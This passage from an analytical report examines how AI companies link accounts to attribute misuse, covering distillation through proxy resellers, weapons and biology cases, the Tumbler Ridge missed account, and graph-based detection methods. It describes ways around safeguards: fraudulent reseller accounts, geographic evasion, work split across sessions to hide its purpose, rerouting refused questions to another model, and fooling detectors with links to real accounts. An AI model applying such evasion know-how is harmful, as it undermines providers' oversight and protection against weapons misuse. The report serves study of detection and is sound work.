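| Seventy news sites | LKM Company ran them | Who paid for the content |
| Bangladeshi fake news | One person ran 29 accounts | Who, if anyone, directed or funded the work |

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) uses "likely" in saying that the accounts originated in China, that the X accounts were fake and that the operators worked for a particular employer, but it gives no percentages. If three such claims were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 42%.

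"Aligned with" is a weaker claim still, because an account can be aligned with a government or party without any contact with it. All of the Bangladeshi network's output favoured the Awami League, but Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded it. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic thought the operation "plausibly aligned" with the ruling coalition but could not identify the organisation responsible. Anthropic also found that the operator had used the same template to advertise retail brands, which connects those brands to the marketer but not to the marketer's politics.

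### Covert resale and distillation

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so people and companies there often buy access from proxy resellers, who provide it through accounts they control. According to Anthropic, resellers open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards, and also use stolen API keys. AI laboratories that want Claude's answers for distillation are among the heaviest users of this resold access.

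In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three laboratories had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each, which a busy software developer could also reach, so they stood out mainly as a group.

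The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had coordinated timing, which suggests that one party was directing the traffic. Those links don't show who that party was, so Anthropic used other evidence, including request metadata, to identify DeepSeek.

The difference matters because resellers serve many customers at once. The proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts in the February report mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

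In an even clearer example from the September report, people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards and connected through household internet lines. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic then found that some of the accounts had also been carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The three competitors seem only to have shared a supplier, but an investigator who took shared accounts as proof of a common operation would have concluded that they were running one campaign together.

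### Why a link to a pool identifies the reseller and not the customer

When an ordinary customer uses Claude, the payment card, internet connection and software usually belong to that customer or an employer. A reseller replaces all three. The customer sends a prompt to the reseller's server, which chooses one of its accounts, forwards the prompt and passes back the answer. The customer's next prompt may go through a different account, and the first account may next carry someone else's prompt. Anthropic sees the reseller's card and connection every time.

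Suppose a reseller has 5,000 accounts and 200 customers, and pays for all the accounts with one card. The chance that two requests share that card is 100% whether they come from the same customer or different ones, so m/u is 1. The match is strong evidence that both requests went through one reseller, but it doesn't change the odds that they came from one customer.

The volume of abuse can mislead in the same way. If one of the 200 customers is a laboratory that sends 90% of the requests as part of a distillation campaign, someone who looks only at the traffic would think the whole pool was devoted to distillation. But the other 199 customers had nothing to do with it, so a customer picked at random has only a 0.5% chance of being the laboratory.

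An investigator who wants to separate a reseller's customers needs something that passes through the reseller unchanged, usually the prompt. Alibaba's software added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before it answered. Requests with that instruction probably come from the same customer, whichever accounts sent them. Anthropic could also pick out a single customer's work on a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application for virus research.

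But even a prompt can come from someone who never chose to use Claude. Moonshot silently forwarded requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Over ten days, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One came from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who revealed internal code and working passwords. Anthropic acknowledges that the engineer had no way of knowing Claude was involved, but anyone who saw only the prompts and the accounts would probably think the engineer was using a fraudulent account to get around Anthropic's ban on access from China.

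DeepSeek did the same to selected users who reached its models through outside coding tools. Xiaomi instead saved users' conversations with its own models and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data, so a person's words could appear in Anthropic's logs after the conversation had ended.

A user who isn't to blame for the access may still be responsible for other misuse. Another Kimi user whose request was rerouted, and whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera footage tracking one individual. Investigators have to treat the surveillance request as evidence about that user and the rerouting as evidence about Moonshot.

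A reseller's customers can also be its victims. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. A customer's own genuine account could then become part of another reseller's pool of accounts. The account's traffic would link it to that reseller, even though the owner's login had been stolen.

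Linking accounts can also fail to identify the laboratory that obtains the data. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The people in those conversations had used Claude through intermediaries, which logged and sold the conversations. SenseTime did not need any Claude accounts for that part of its training data, so no payment card or internet connection used for an account could have led to SenseTime.

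Anthropic attributes proxy accounts to a specific organisation where it can, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It can close a reseller's fraudulent accounts without judging the customers, because the reseller broke the rules by creating those accounts. If a customer also has a genuine account, paid for with their own card, banning it would require evidence of what the customer did.

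### How strong is each kind of evidence?

Infrastructure is the best evidence of common control when only one party could have controlled it. The deployment behind the 70 news sites nearly meets that standard, and DeepSeek's shared payment methods are strong evidence when combined with coordinated timing. But infrastructure usually identifies whoever set up the accounts or websites. If that was an intermediary, such as the resellers or the advertising agency, the infrastructure doesn't reveal the intermediary's clients.

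Content can lead investigators to those clients, but its strength as evidence varies widely. Alibaba's fixed instruction and the word-for-word Sputnik match are highly specific, but the Marcos images are less so because anyone could have reused them. Investigators can learn who controls an organisation from a document that discusses staff salaries, if the writer had no reason to lie.

How strongly a link supports an accusation depends on what else could explain it. Anthropic claims that MiniMax secretly runs a reseller that offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the reseller's purpose is to harvest training data, but an ordinary reseller in China would also have good reason to specialise in models that its customers can't buy directly. Evidence of ownership would be far more convincing. Anthropic states that MiniMax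 set up the reseller through a shell company, but does not disclose how it found this out.

Outside corroboration is the only evidence that does not depend on trusting the company, and it has to concern the claim in question. In the "Dark Clark" case, the Bolivian government publicly denied a story the operation had spread using a fake recording. The denial confirms that the story reached the public but can't show that Russians made the recording. INPACT's work on the Central African Republic goes further because it independently confirmed who was in the network. Lautman reports that INPACT also found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a Politology coordinator there. This payment link was found outside the AI companies, but it did not establish a connection to "Dark Clark".

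The distillation cases have less of this support. Anthropic says that industry partners saw the same actors on their own platforms "in some cases", but it does not name the partners or the cases. It also compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's public product roadmap, which outsiders can look up. Since Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses, evidence published by a partner would add more than another statement of high confidence from Anthropic.

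## What do links reveal, and miss, about people seeking weapons or planning violence?

Covert resale and distillation take thousands of accounts, so investigators have plenty of links to follow. People who want to build a weapon or attack a school are much rarer, and they may use only one or two accounts. Anthropic published six conventional weapons cases in September 2026, and in three of them it mentions banning a single account. With only one account, investigators have to link the user's conversations to each other or the user to an institution. Because offenders are so rare, even a good signal will flag mostly innocent people.

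Missing an offender can also lead to far more harm. Anthropic considers biological misuse especially concerning because an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper supplies and equipment have removed some practical obstacles. The potential harm is a good reason to investigate on weaker evidence than a provider would want for a spam campaign, but it doesn't make the evidence more reliable.

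The content of the requests is less useful than usual, since much of what a scientist needs to know to develop a vaccine could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Anthropic argues that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, and that more capable ones make their work look beneficial. This is plausible, and it would mean that a conversation that looks like medical research can't clear the person who had it. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, calls it "an incredibly nuanced situation". Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate and chose to err on the side of caution.

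### Ordinary requests and a revealing memo

In one of the weapons cases, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers, draft requests for quotes and write tender documents. The goods included magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and oxygen systems for aircrews. A buyer for a hospital or an airline might ask for similar help, and Anthropic notes that each request seemed "individually mundane".

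The clearest evidence came from briefings that the user had Claude write for a director. The briefings acknowledged that European trade controls blocked direct supply and explained how to send the goods to Russia through a third country. Without them, an investigator would have seen a Russian buyer using Chinese intermediaries to get equipment with both civilian and military uses. That is suspicious, but the user claimed the magnetometers were for civilian biomedical work.

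Connecting conversations within one account carries less risk of blaming a stranger than connecting accounts does, but not everything in the account is necessarily part of a weapons programme. The same user won a contract to build a hospital for a unit of Russia's National Guard, and Anthropic could not confirm that all the customers had ties to the Russian government or defence industry.

Other users deliberately split up their work. A group in northern Yemen spread the development of guided rockets over many sessions so that no single session would reveal its purpose. The group test-fired a rocket, which seems to have failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anyone who reads those sessions together can have little doubt about what the group was doing.

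### Nine accounts and one drone project

Links between accounts mattered more in the case of a small team of Russia-based freelancers. They used Claude to write software for a swarm of exploding drones, which they designed to choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic identified nine accounts associated with the group, eight of which contained only ordinary freelance work.

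Anthropic says it banned accounts associated with the group, but not whether the eight were among them. They probably were, because Anthropic explains in introducing its four weapons-development cases that "disrupted" means it "banned every account we could link to the actor".

Whether that was fair depends on who used the other eight accounts, which Anthropic doesn't disclose. If the drone developers used all nine, Anthropic banned only people responsible for the project. But if some accounts belonged to teammates who only built websites, those people lost access because of a colleague's work. Only one of the nine accounts had anything to do with weapons, about the same proportion as in the imaginary design firm where one employee in ten invented reviews.

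The timing of the drone project is still a reason to be wary of the eight. The group created its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the project in mid-May, so a reviewer who checked all nine in April would presumably have found nothing. A clean history didn't guarantee that an account's user would do nothing wrong later. That could justify monitoring the eight, but it isn't evidence that their users had done anything wrong.

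Anthropic also had a simpler reason to ban the team's accounts: the team used rented servers to get around its geographic restrictions, which breaks the rules whatever Claude is used for. Closing an account for that reason doesn't accuse its holder of building weapons. But passing all nine names to another company or a government in a file about killer drones would implicitly accuse each person.

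### A virus researcher on a crowded account

In one of Anthropic's five biology cases, someone used an account to produce a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The applicant's laboratory had ties to a state. The account was new, registered with a random email address, and run through servers that hid the user's location. Its logins came from proxies also used by a banned account farm, a business that creates accounts in bulk.

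The account was a reseller's relay, although it looks as if one scientist was trying hard to hide. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The grant application was one customer's work and took about an hour.

As in the distillation cases, the shared proxies were evidence about the reseller, not its customers. The application was ambiguous, because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus, but Anthropic points out that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Anthropic's filters let the request through.

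Anthropic describes the people in all five cases as working scientists, does not assert that they intended harm, and withholds their names because publishing them could endanger the scientists. It was able to ban two of them, who worked on venoms and toxins, without making an accusation its evidence couldn't support, because they had used Claude from countries where it isn't available.

### What does an employer prove?

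Providers often can't tell from the text of a request whether it is for medicine or weapons work, so Anthropic argues that they will also need "account and institutional signals to verify user legitimacy". Its best example is another grant application, for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute.

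Anthropic's filter had blocked every request, but the topic and the institute together worried the company enough to investigate further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. The platform's developer later set up another company's model to answer the questions Claude refused. An investigator who ignored the institute might have closed the case after the first refusal.

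An institution can also have a purpose that its staff don't know about. Anthropic's historical example is Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A provider that looked only at what each researcher knew and intended would have cleared nearly all of them and helped the programme. This is the strongest argument for considering affiliation. It supports refusing to help the programme, but it doesn't support treating a junior scientist there as a weapon maker, because most of the researchers took part in the common operation without any personal wrongdoing.

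Affiliation also affects what a user could do with an answer. Data on one bird flu researcher suggested that the research group probably had physical access to the virus. The researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Affiliation with a respected laboratory makes a legitimate purpose more likely but also makes a dangerous result more feasible, so an investigator can't simply count it for or against the user.

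The best evidence against relying on affiliation is Anthropic's own search of 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both civilian and military use.

The search also doesn't show how much an affiliation should count, because Anthropic reports no comparison with institutions it trusts. If the same proportion of projects at an ordinary university had military potential, a link to a distrusted institution wouldn't help an investigator judge whether a project had such potential. The link might still help predict what the institution would do with the results, but that would need separate evidence.

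An affiliation is weaker evidence when more people share it. In the venom case, Anthropic cites international concerns about work on a certain class of toxins in the researcher's country. Those concerns apply equally to every toxicologist there, including those developing painkillers, and developing painkillers was one of this researcher's stated aims. A link to a named laboratory with a known role in a weapons programme would be much better evidence.

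Signs of concealment don't necessarily add much either. Anthropic takes the bird flu researcher's hidden location and anonymous email address as signs that the researcher wanted to stay covert. But as with the VPNs in OpenAI's Chinese cases, the hidden location is mostly explained by the user being in a country the company doesn't serve. It therefore adds little to what the foreign institution already shows.

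Users can also give false affiliations. One user who was drafting specifications for a weapon to stop torpedoes claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, but Anthropic believes the user was connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer. A rule that penalises users for having a military employer could therefore miss people who lie about where they work, while penalising an honest doctor at a military hospital.

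Anthropic linked another user to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. The user was building software to plan attacks on air defences, and partway through changed the default targets to 12 sites in Taiwan. Anthropic could have banned the account for that work alone, without knowing who employed the user. Affiliation matters most when the conduct is ambiguous, which is also when a mistake is most likely. It justifies looking more closely at an account, but is a poor reason by itself for a ban. Anthropic would like to rely instead on trusted access, in which a provider checks researchers before giving them its most capable biology tools.

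### The second account at Tumbler Ridge

Banned users often come back. Anthropic noticed that the operator of the platform for life scientists had regained access to Claude within days of the ban in May 2026 and was soon using subscriptions under new identities. In another case, which ended with eight deaths, OpenAI missed a returning user.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to Mother Jones (2026), and some staff debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk, so OpenAI banned the account without reporting it. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home and six people at the local secondary school,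 and then killed herself.

OpenAI found her second account only after her name became public. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the attack. OpenAI already had a system for finding new accounts opened by banned users, including people banned over violence, but it had missed this one. Once OpenAI discovered the account, it gave the details to the police.

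O'Leary promised to strengthen that system and prioritise the highest-risk offenders. OpenAI would also periodically review how readily its software flags possible violence, keep revising its criteria for going to the police, set up a direct contact with Canadian police and guide distressed users to local help. It had already changed the criteria to allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the first account. The letter contains no figures for how many returning users the system catches and no target for improvement, so outsiders can't check whether detection has got better.

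Later developments have mostly concerned the decision not to call the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it in April (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Families sued the same month, and one of their complaints also accuses OpenAI of failing to act when the second account appeared (Michigan Public, 2026). Another 30 complaints followed in September, and OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

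By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company asked a judge to dismiss them all and argued that it had no duty to warn the police. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the first account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, read large parts of the chat history and found that Van Rootselaar used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). If so, the new account's user had mentioned an earlier ban in its chats. That wouldn't have told OpenAI which banned account was hers, and people banned by mistake say similar things. But together with violent content, it would have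 been a strong reason for an employee to look at the account.

Follman has asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account and has not received an answer. OpenAI has said it was unaware of the account, but software can flag an account without anyone reading the alert.

*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on December 3, a US judge ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs may confirm what she wrote about the ban, but they are less likely to show whether her two accounts shared a device, an address or a phone number.

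### What can one missed account show?

Tumbler Ridge shows that OpenAI didn't catch every banned user who returned, even among people it had banned over violence. But the case can't show whether OpenAI caught 20% or 99% of returning users, and OpenAI hasn't published how many banned users return or how many it catches. Most other misses are invisible to the public, because a returning user who never hurts anyone is unlikely to make the news. Users whom OpenAI catches at sign-up are unlikely to make the news either.

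The discovery in February also doesn't prove that OpenAI could have found the account earlier. After the attack, OpenAI was looking for one named person's accounts, but before it, the system had to compare new accounts with all the banned ones, which produces far more chance matches.

Whether more aggressive linking would have helped depends on why the system failed. The two accounts may have shared an address or a device but matched too weakly to be linked, in which case a lower threshold would have found the second account. Or Van Rootselaar may have used a new email address, phone number and connection, leaving nothing to match at any threshold. OpenAI hasn't said which happened.

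Linking the two accounts might not have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had found the second account and judged it by the standard it used in June 2025, it might only have banned that account too. But a user who returns after a ban and keeps writing about killing people is more worrying than either account alone, and the combined record might have persuaded OpenAI to call the police. OpenAI could have reported the first account without linking it to the second.

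A lower threshold would also flag some siblings of banned teenagers, classmates on their school network, and strangers who bought their old phones. The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't show how many of these people there would be for each dangerous user found.

OpenAI has warned that "over-enforcement" in reporting users to the police could distress young people and invade their privacy, according to MobileSyrup (2026). The company had an obvious interest in this argument, because it was defending its decision not to report Van Rootselaar. The concern is still serious, especially when a report depends on a link between accounts, because the police might question a teenager about threats written by a phone's previous owner.

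The case better supports a narrower measure, close to the priority O'Leary promised. People banned over credible-sounding violence are presumably a small fraction of all banned users, and a ban gives them a reason to open another account. OpenAI could therefore have staff check even weak matches to this group, as long as a match leads someone to read the new account and doesn't trigger an automatic ban.

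## How does suspicion spread from account to account, and how do errors spread with it?

One reviewer can examine nine accounts linked to an abusive one, but if there are thousands, a company needs software that spreads suspicion along the links and scores each account. AI companies disclose little about their methods, so most of the evidence on how well such software works comes from social networks, auction sites and antivirus software.

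### Joining everything connected

The simplest method treats each cluster as one unit, however long the chains of links within it. It is quick and works well when the shared feature is almost unique, like the deployment identifier behind the 70 fake news sites. But it ignores how strong each link is. If a scam network has 300 accounts and a law firm has 200, one false link between them merges them into a cluster of 500.

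Linking items by common features puts nearly all of them in one cluster. *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that the security company Symantec built to find malicious software. The system linked 48 million computers to the 903 million files on them, and one cluster contained 99.77% of the computers and files, because most Windows computers have many of the same system files and popular programs. Flagging everything connected to a known virus as malicious would have flagged almost every file in the data, including parts of Windows.

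### Random walks from trusted or abusive seeds

A random walk starts at one account, follows a randomly chosen link to another, and repeats this a few times. It is more likely to end at an account with many short routes back to the start than at one with a single distant connection. The chance of ending at each account can therefore serve as a score, which measures suspicion if the walk starts from abusive accounts and trust if it starts from genuine ones.

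SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, tested on the Spanish social network Tuenti, starts from genuine accounts. It assumes that fake accounts can easily befriend each other but rarely make friends with real people, so a short walk that starts among real people seldom reaches a fake. It works as follows:

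1. Staff check a small number of accounts by hand and divide a fixed amount of trust among the genuine ones.
2. At each step, every account splits its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them.
3. The software stops after a few steps and divides each account's trust by its number of friends, so that popular accounts don't rank higher just for being popular.
4. Staff inspect the accounts with the lowest scores.

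It is essential to stop spreading trust early. In an example with five real accounts and four fakes, every real account had more trust per friend than any fake after four steps. After more than 50 steps, the trust had spread evenly and the scores no longer separated the two groups.

Tuenti had about 11 million accounts at the time of the test. Staff inspected the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, all of which were fake, then checked random samples higher up the list. About 90% of the lowest 200,000 accounts were fake, but above that the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then 10%, because some fakes had befriended many real people. For comparison, only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake.

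SybilRank greatly helped Tuenti's inspectors, but it would have been a poor basis for automatic bans because, at 90% precision, about 20,000 of the 200,000 accounts belonged to real people. Cao and colleagues designed it to guide manual inspection for this reason. They could not reveal how many fakes Tuenti had in total, so outsiders can't calculate the recall.

Real people can also rank low because they have few connections to the accounts that staff trusted first. Cao and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing those accounts from across Tuenti's communities and by leaving out very new users, who had not had time to make friends.

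The problem would be much worse on an AI service, which has no friendships to follow. A customer who pays with her own card and works from home may have no link to any other account, so trust would never reach her, even though her isolation is no reason to suspect her. It makes more sense for an AI company to start from abusive accounts.

*SybilBelief* (2013) describes a method called CIA, which starts its random walks from accounts already labelled malicious. Another method, SybilWalk, uses both accounts labelled fake and accounts labelled real. According to *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, SybilWalk scores an account by the chance that a random walk from it reaches the "fake" label before the "real" one, and classifies the account as fake if that chance is above 50%. The survey describes this approach as more robust when some of the labels are wrong.

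A walk from an abusive seed also divides suspicion among the seed's neighbours. Each receives a third of the suspicion at the first step if three other accounts use the seed's IP address, but only 1/49,999 if 49,999 others do. A shared address therefore counts for less when more accounts use it, even if nobody has flagged it as crowded.

### Belief propagation, worked by hand

Belief propagation estimates the probability that each account is abusive. It starts with a prior for each account, the probability before considering any links. The algorithm then passes a "message" from each account along each of its links, which raises or lowers the probability for the account at the other end. It repeats this until the probabilities settle.

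How much a message changes the probability depends on the edge factor, a pair of numbers for how compatible two linked accounts' states are. For example, the factor might be 0.8 when both accounts are abusive or both are innocent, and 0.2 when only one is abusive. Koutra's thesis, *Exploring and Making Sense of Large Graphs*, uses the same numbers to illustrate how Democrats tend to know Democrats and Republicans tend to know Republicans.

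Now suppose a seed account is 95% likely to be abusive and has a link to one other account. The seed's message has two parts:

- support for "abusive": 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77
- support for "innocent": 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23

If the neighbour has a neutral prior of 50%, it now scores 77%. But a neutral prior means that half of all accounts are abusive. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, the calculation becomes:

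(0.001 × 0.77) / (0.001 × 0.77 + 0.999 × 0.23) = 0.33%

The link more than triples the neighbour's probability of being abusive, but the neighbour is still 99.7% likely to be innocent. An investigator who sees a score of 77% needs to know which prior produced it.

Suspicion fades with distance from the seed account. With neutral priors, an account two hops away scores about 66% and an account three hops away about 60%. The scores approach 50% rather than zero because 50% is the software's default for an account with no evidence either way.

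### What the edge factor means

An account's score depends on the prior as well as on the 0.8. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an account linked to a known abuser scores only 0.4%. The 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that 80% of accounts linked to an abuser are abusive, although *NetProbe* (Pandit, Chau and colleagues, 2007) defines the factor in much this way, as the probability of a node's state given its neighbour's state.

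A link to an account that is certain to be abusive multiplies the odds of abuse by a factor of 0.8/0.2, or 4. This multiplier resembles the weight of a signal in record linkage, except that it concerns whether both accounts are abusive instead of whether they have the same operator. The 0.8 is also not the probability that the link is genuine.

Conversely, a link to a certainly innocent account divides the odds by 4. If the neighbour in the example also has a link to an ordinary account with a prior of 0.1%, the neighbour's score falls from 0.33% to about 0.08%, which is lower than if it had no links. An operator could exploit this by connecting abusive accounts to ordinary ones. *Friend or Faux* (2020), a study of fake accounts on Facebook, warns that attackers may fool these methods by building dense connections between fake and real users.

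People usually choose the factor by judgement. Pandit and colleagues set theirs by hand and left learning it from data for future work. Chau and colleagues used 0.501 and 0.499, so a single link had almost no effect on a file's odds of being safe, but links to 1,000 computers known for certain to be reliable would multiply those odds by about 55. With 0.8 and 0.2, four such links would multiply the odds by 256.

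### Why loops count the same evidence twice

Belief propagation gives exact answers when the links form a tree, meaning there is only one route between any two accounts. It can give wrong answers when the links form loops. Suppose the 95% seed, Anna's account and Ben's account are all linked to each other because their owners use the same office wifi. The seed's suspicion reaches Anna's account both directly and through Ben's, and the software counts it twice.

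Some of the suspicion returns to the seed. With neutral priors for Anna and Ben, the seed's score rises from 95% to about 98% without any new evidence about it. Anna and Ben each score about 88%, compared with 77% for a single link.

The error is worse in a bigger office. If ten accounts are all linked to each other and one of them is the seed, the other nine each score above 99.99%. No correct calculation could put them above 95%, because the only evidence against any of them is the 95% suspicion of the seed.

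Removing the loops wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the remaining links would still all have one cause, the office wifi.

### How well did belief propagation work in tests?

Pandit and colleagues built NetProbe to find fraud on eBay. They observed that fraudsters avoided trading with each other, because eBay could have used those trades to find and close all their accounts together. The fraudsters got good ratings from "accomplice" accounts, which also traded normally with honest people. NetProbe therefore sorts users into fraudsters, accomplices and honest users.

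In artificial networks with planted fraud rings, NetProbe found almost all the fraudulent accounts, and its precision was nearly always above 90%. The evidence from eBay is much weaker. Pandit and colleagues ran NetProbe on about 66,000 users, and it flagged all ten fraudsters they had confirmed by other means. They could not check everyone else it flagged, so they compared recent feedback. About 2.6% of the feedback for supposed fraudsters was negative, compared with 1.6% for supposedly honest users. That difference is consistent with NetProbe identifying real fraudsters, but it can't show how many of the flagged users were innocent.

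NetProbe's edge factors could also hurt the fraudsters' victims. If an account has traded with someone who is certainly a fraudster, that trade counts 18 times as strongly towards the account being an accomplice as towards it being honest. But the customers whom the fraudster cheated have traded with the fraudster too.

The Polonium test was much larger and had better labels. Symantec's experts had already classified many files as safe or malicious, and Chau and colleagues hid a tenth of these labels to test the system. When allowed to flag 1% of safe files by mistake, it detected 87.1% of the malicious files that appeared on at least four computers, but only 48% of those that appeared on two or three. With so few computers, slightly wrong information about one of them could change a file's score a lot. An AI customer with only two or three links would be hard to score for the same reason.

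Symantec could accept a false positive rate of 1% because its other tools could correct most of the mistakes, but that rate would be far too high for automatic bans. If an AI service had 100 million accounts and 1 in 1,000 were abusive, a system as accurate as Polonium would flag about 87,000 abusive accounts and 999,000 innocent ones.

### Are these methods really different?

*Exploring and Making Sense of Large Graphs* compares random walks, belief propagation and semi-supervised learning, which looks for scores that match the known labels and vary little between neighbours. The thesis calls all three "guilt-by-association" methods and shows that they lead to very similar equations. Each starts from what is known about the seeds, then adds the effect of their neighbours, their neighbours' neighbours, and so on.

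The thesis also proposes a faster approximation of belief propagation, with conditions under which its scores are sure to settle. One condition is that the edge factor exceeds 0.5 by less than

1 / (2 × (1 + d))

where d is the largest number of links that any account has. If one account has links to 50,000 others, the factor must be below about 0.50001. The scores may still settle with a larger factor, but the guarantee holds only if each link counts for almost nothing.

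So switching between these methods is unlikely to fix a bad set of links. All of them assume that linked accounts tend to be alike, although belief propagation can also handle cases where accounts tend to link to a different type, as NetProbe does with fraudsters and accomplices.

### What have graph neural networks added?

Graph neural networks learn from labelled examples how to combine an account's own data with its neighbours'. Nobody has to choose an edge factor by hand, and the networks can use many features at once, such as an account's age and how often it sends requests.

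Most graph neural networks assume that neighbours are alike. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains that a standard network averages each node with its neighbours, which makes the signal clearer when they share a label but obscures it when they don't. Suppose one scammer and nine students share a library computer, so all ten accounts are linked to one another. If a warning sign is 1 for the scammer and 0 for each student, averaging gives every account a value of 0.1. The scammer now looks less suspicious, the students look more suspicious, and the model can't use this value to tell them apart.

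According to the same overview, fraud researchers had to rebuild the standard tools because of this problem. Some newer networks learn a different way of combining neighbours for each node. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* also describes methods that remove unreliable links before they blur the result. These are improvements for a provider with good labels, since the model can learn that a shared library computer means little. But if the labels come from past bans, the model will also learn the mistakes in those bans.

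### How errors grow along a chain

Suppose each link is genuine 90% of the time and that errors are independent, so a mistake in one link says nothing about the next. A chain of three links then holds only if all three are genuine:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

A chain of five holds 59% of the time, and a chain of seven less than half the time.

Each hop also adds more accounts than the one before, so most of the accounts an investigator finds are at the last hop, where the evidence is weakest. Suppose every account has five links and no two routes lead to the same account. The seed leads to 5 accounts, those lead to 20 more, and those to another 80.

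| Hops from the seed | Accounts | Chance that the chain holds | Accounts reached through a false link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 81% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 80 | 73% | 21.7 |
| Total | 105 | | 26 |

Of the 105 accounts, 26 have no genuine connection to the seed, even though nine in ten links are correct. Some of these 26 are genuinely linked to the account before them in the chain. For example, a false link might lead to a stranger, and a genuine link might then lead to the stranger's husband.

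Errors in different links are often not independent. If an internet provider reassigns a block of addresses, every link based on the old addresses may become false at once. A chain whose links all depend on the same record could hold or fail as a whole, depending on whether that record is correct. The 73% figure is a reasonable starting point only when the links come from different kinds of evidence.

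### When false links merge the network

A company that compares every account with every other needs an extremely low error rate. A set of 100 million accounts contains about 5,000 trillion pairs. If each pair has a 1 in 100 million chance of being falsely linked, there will be about 50 million false links. Each link involves two accounts, so the average account will have one false link.

That average matters because of how clusters grow. Call it c, and suppose false links connect accounts completely at random. Starting from one account, there are on average c accounts one hop away, c² two hops away, c³ three hops away, and so on. If c is below 1, the average size of the cluster that an account belongs to is:

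1 + c + c² + c³ + … = 1/(1 − c)

If c is above 1, each hop reaches more accounts than the last, and the sum has no limit. Growth stops only when the network starts to run out of new accounts, and by then a single cluster contains a large part of the network.

| Average false links per account | Chance of a false link per pair | What happens among 100 million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 million | An account's cluster has 2 members on average |
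| 0.9 | 1 in 111 million | An account's cluster has 10 members on average |
| 0.99 | 1 in 101 million | An account's cluster has 100 members on average |
| 1.5 | 1 in 67 million | One cluster contains about 58% of all accounts |
| 2 | 1 in 50 million | One cluster contains about 80% of all accounts |

A provider whose clusters look sensible at an average of 0.9 false links per account might loosen its linking rule slightly, or gain more customers, and suddenly find that a large share of its users belong to one cluster. More customers can have this effect because, if each pair of accounts has a fixed chance of being falsely linked, doubling the number of accounts also doubles the average number of false links per account.

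### Where real networks differ

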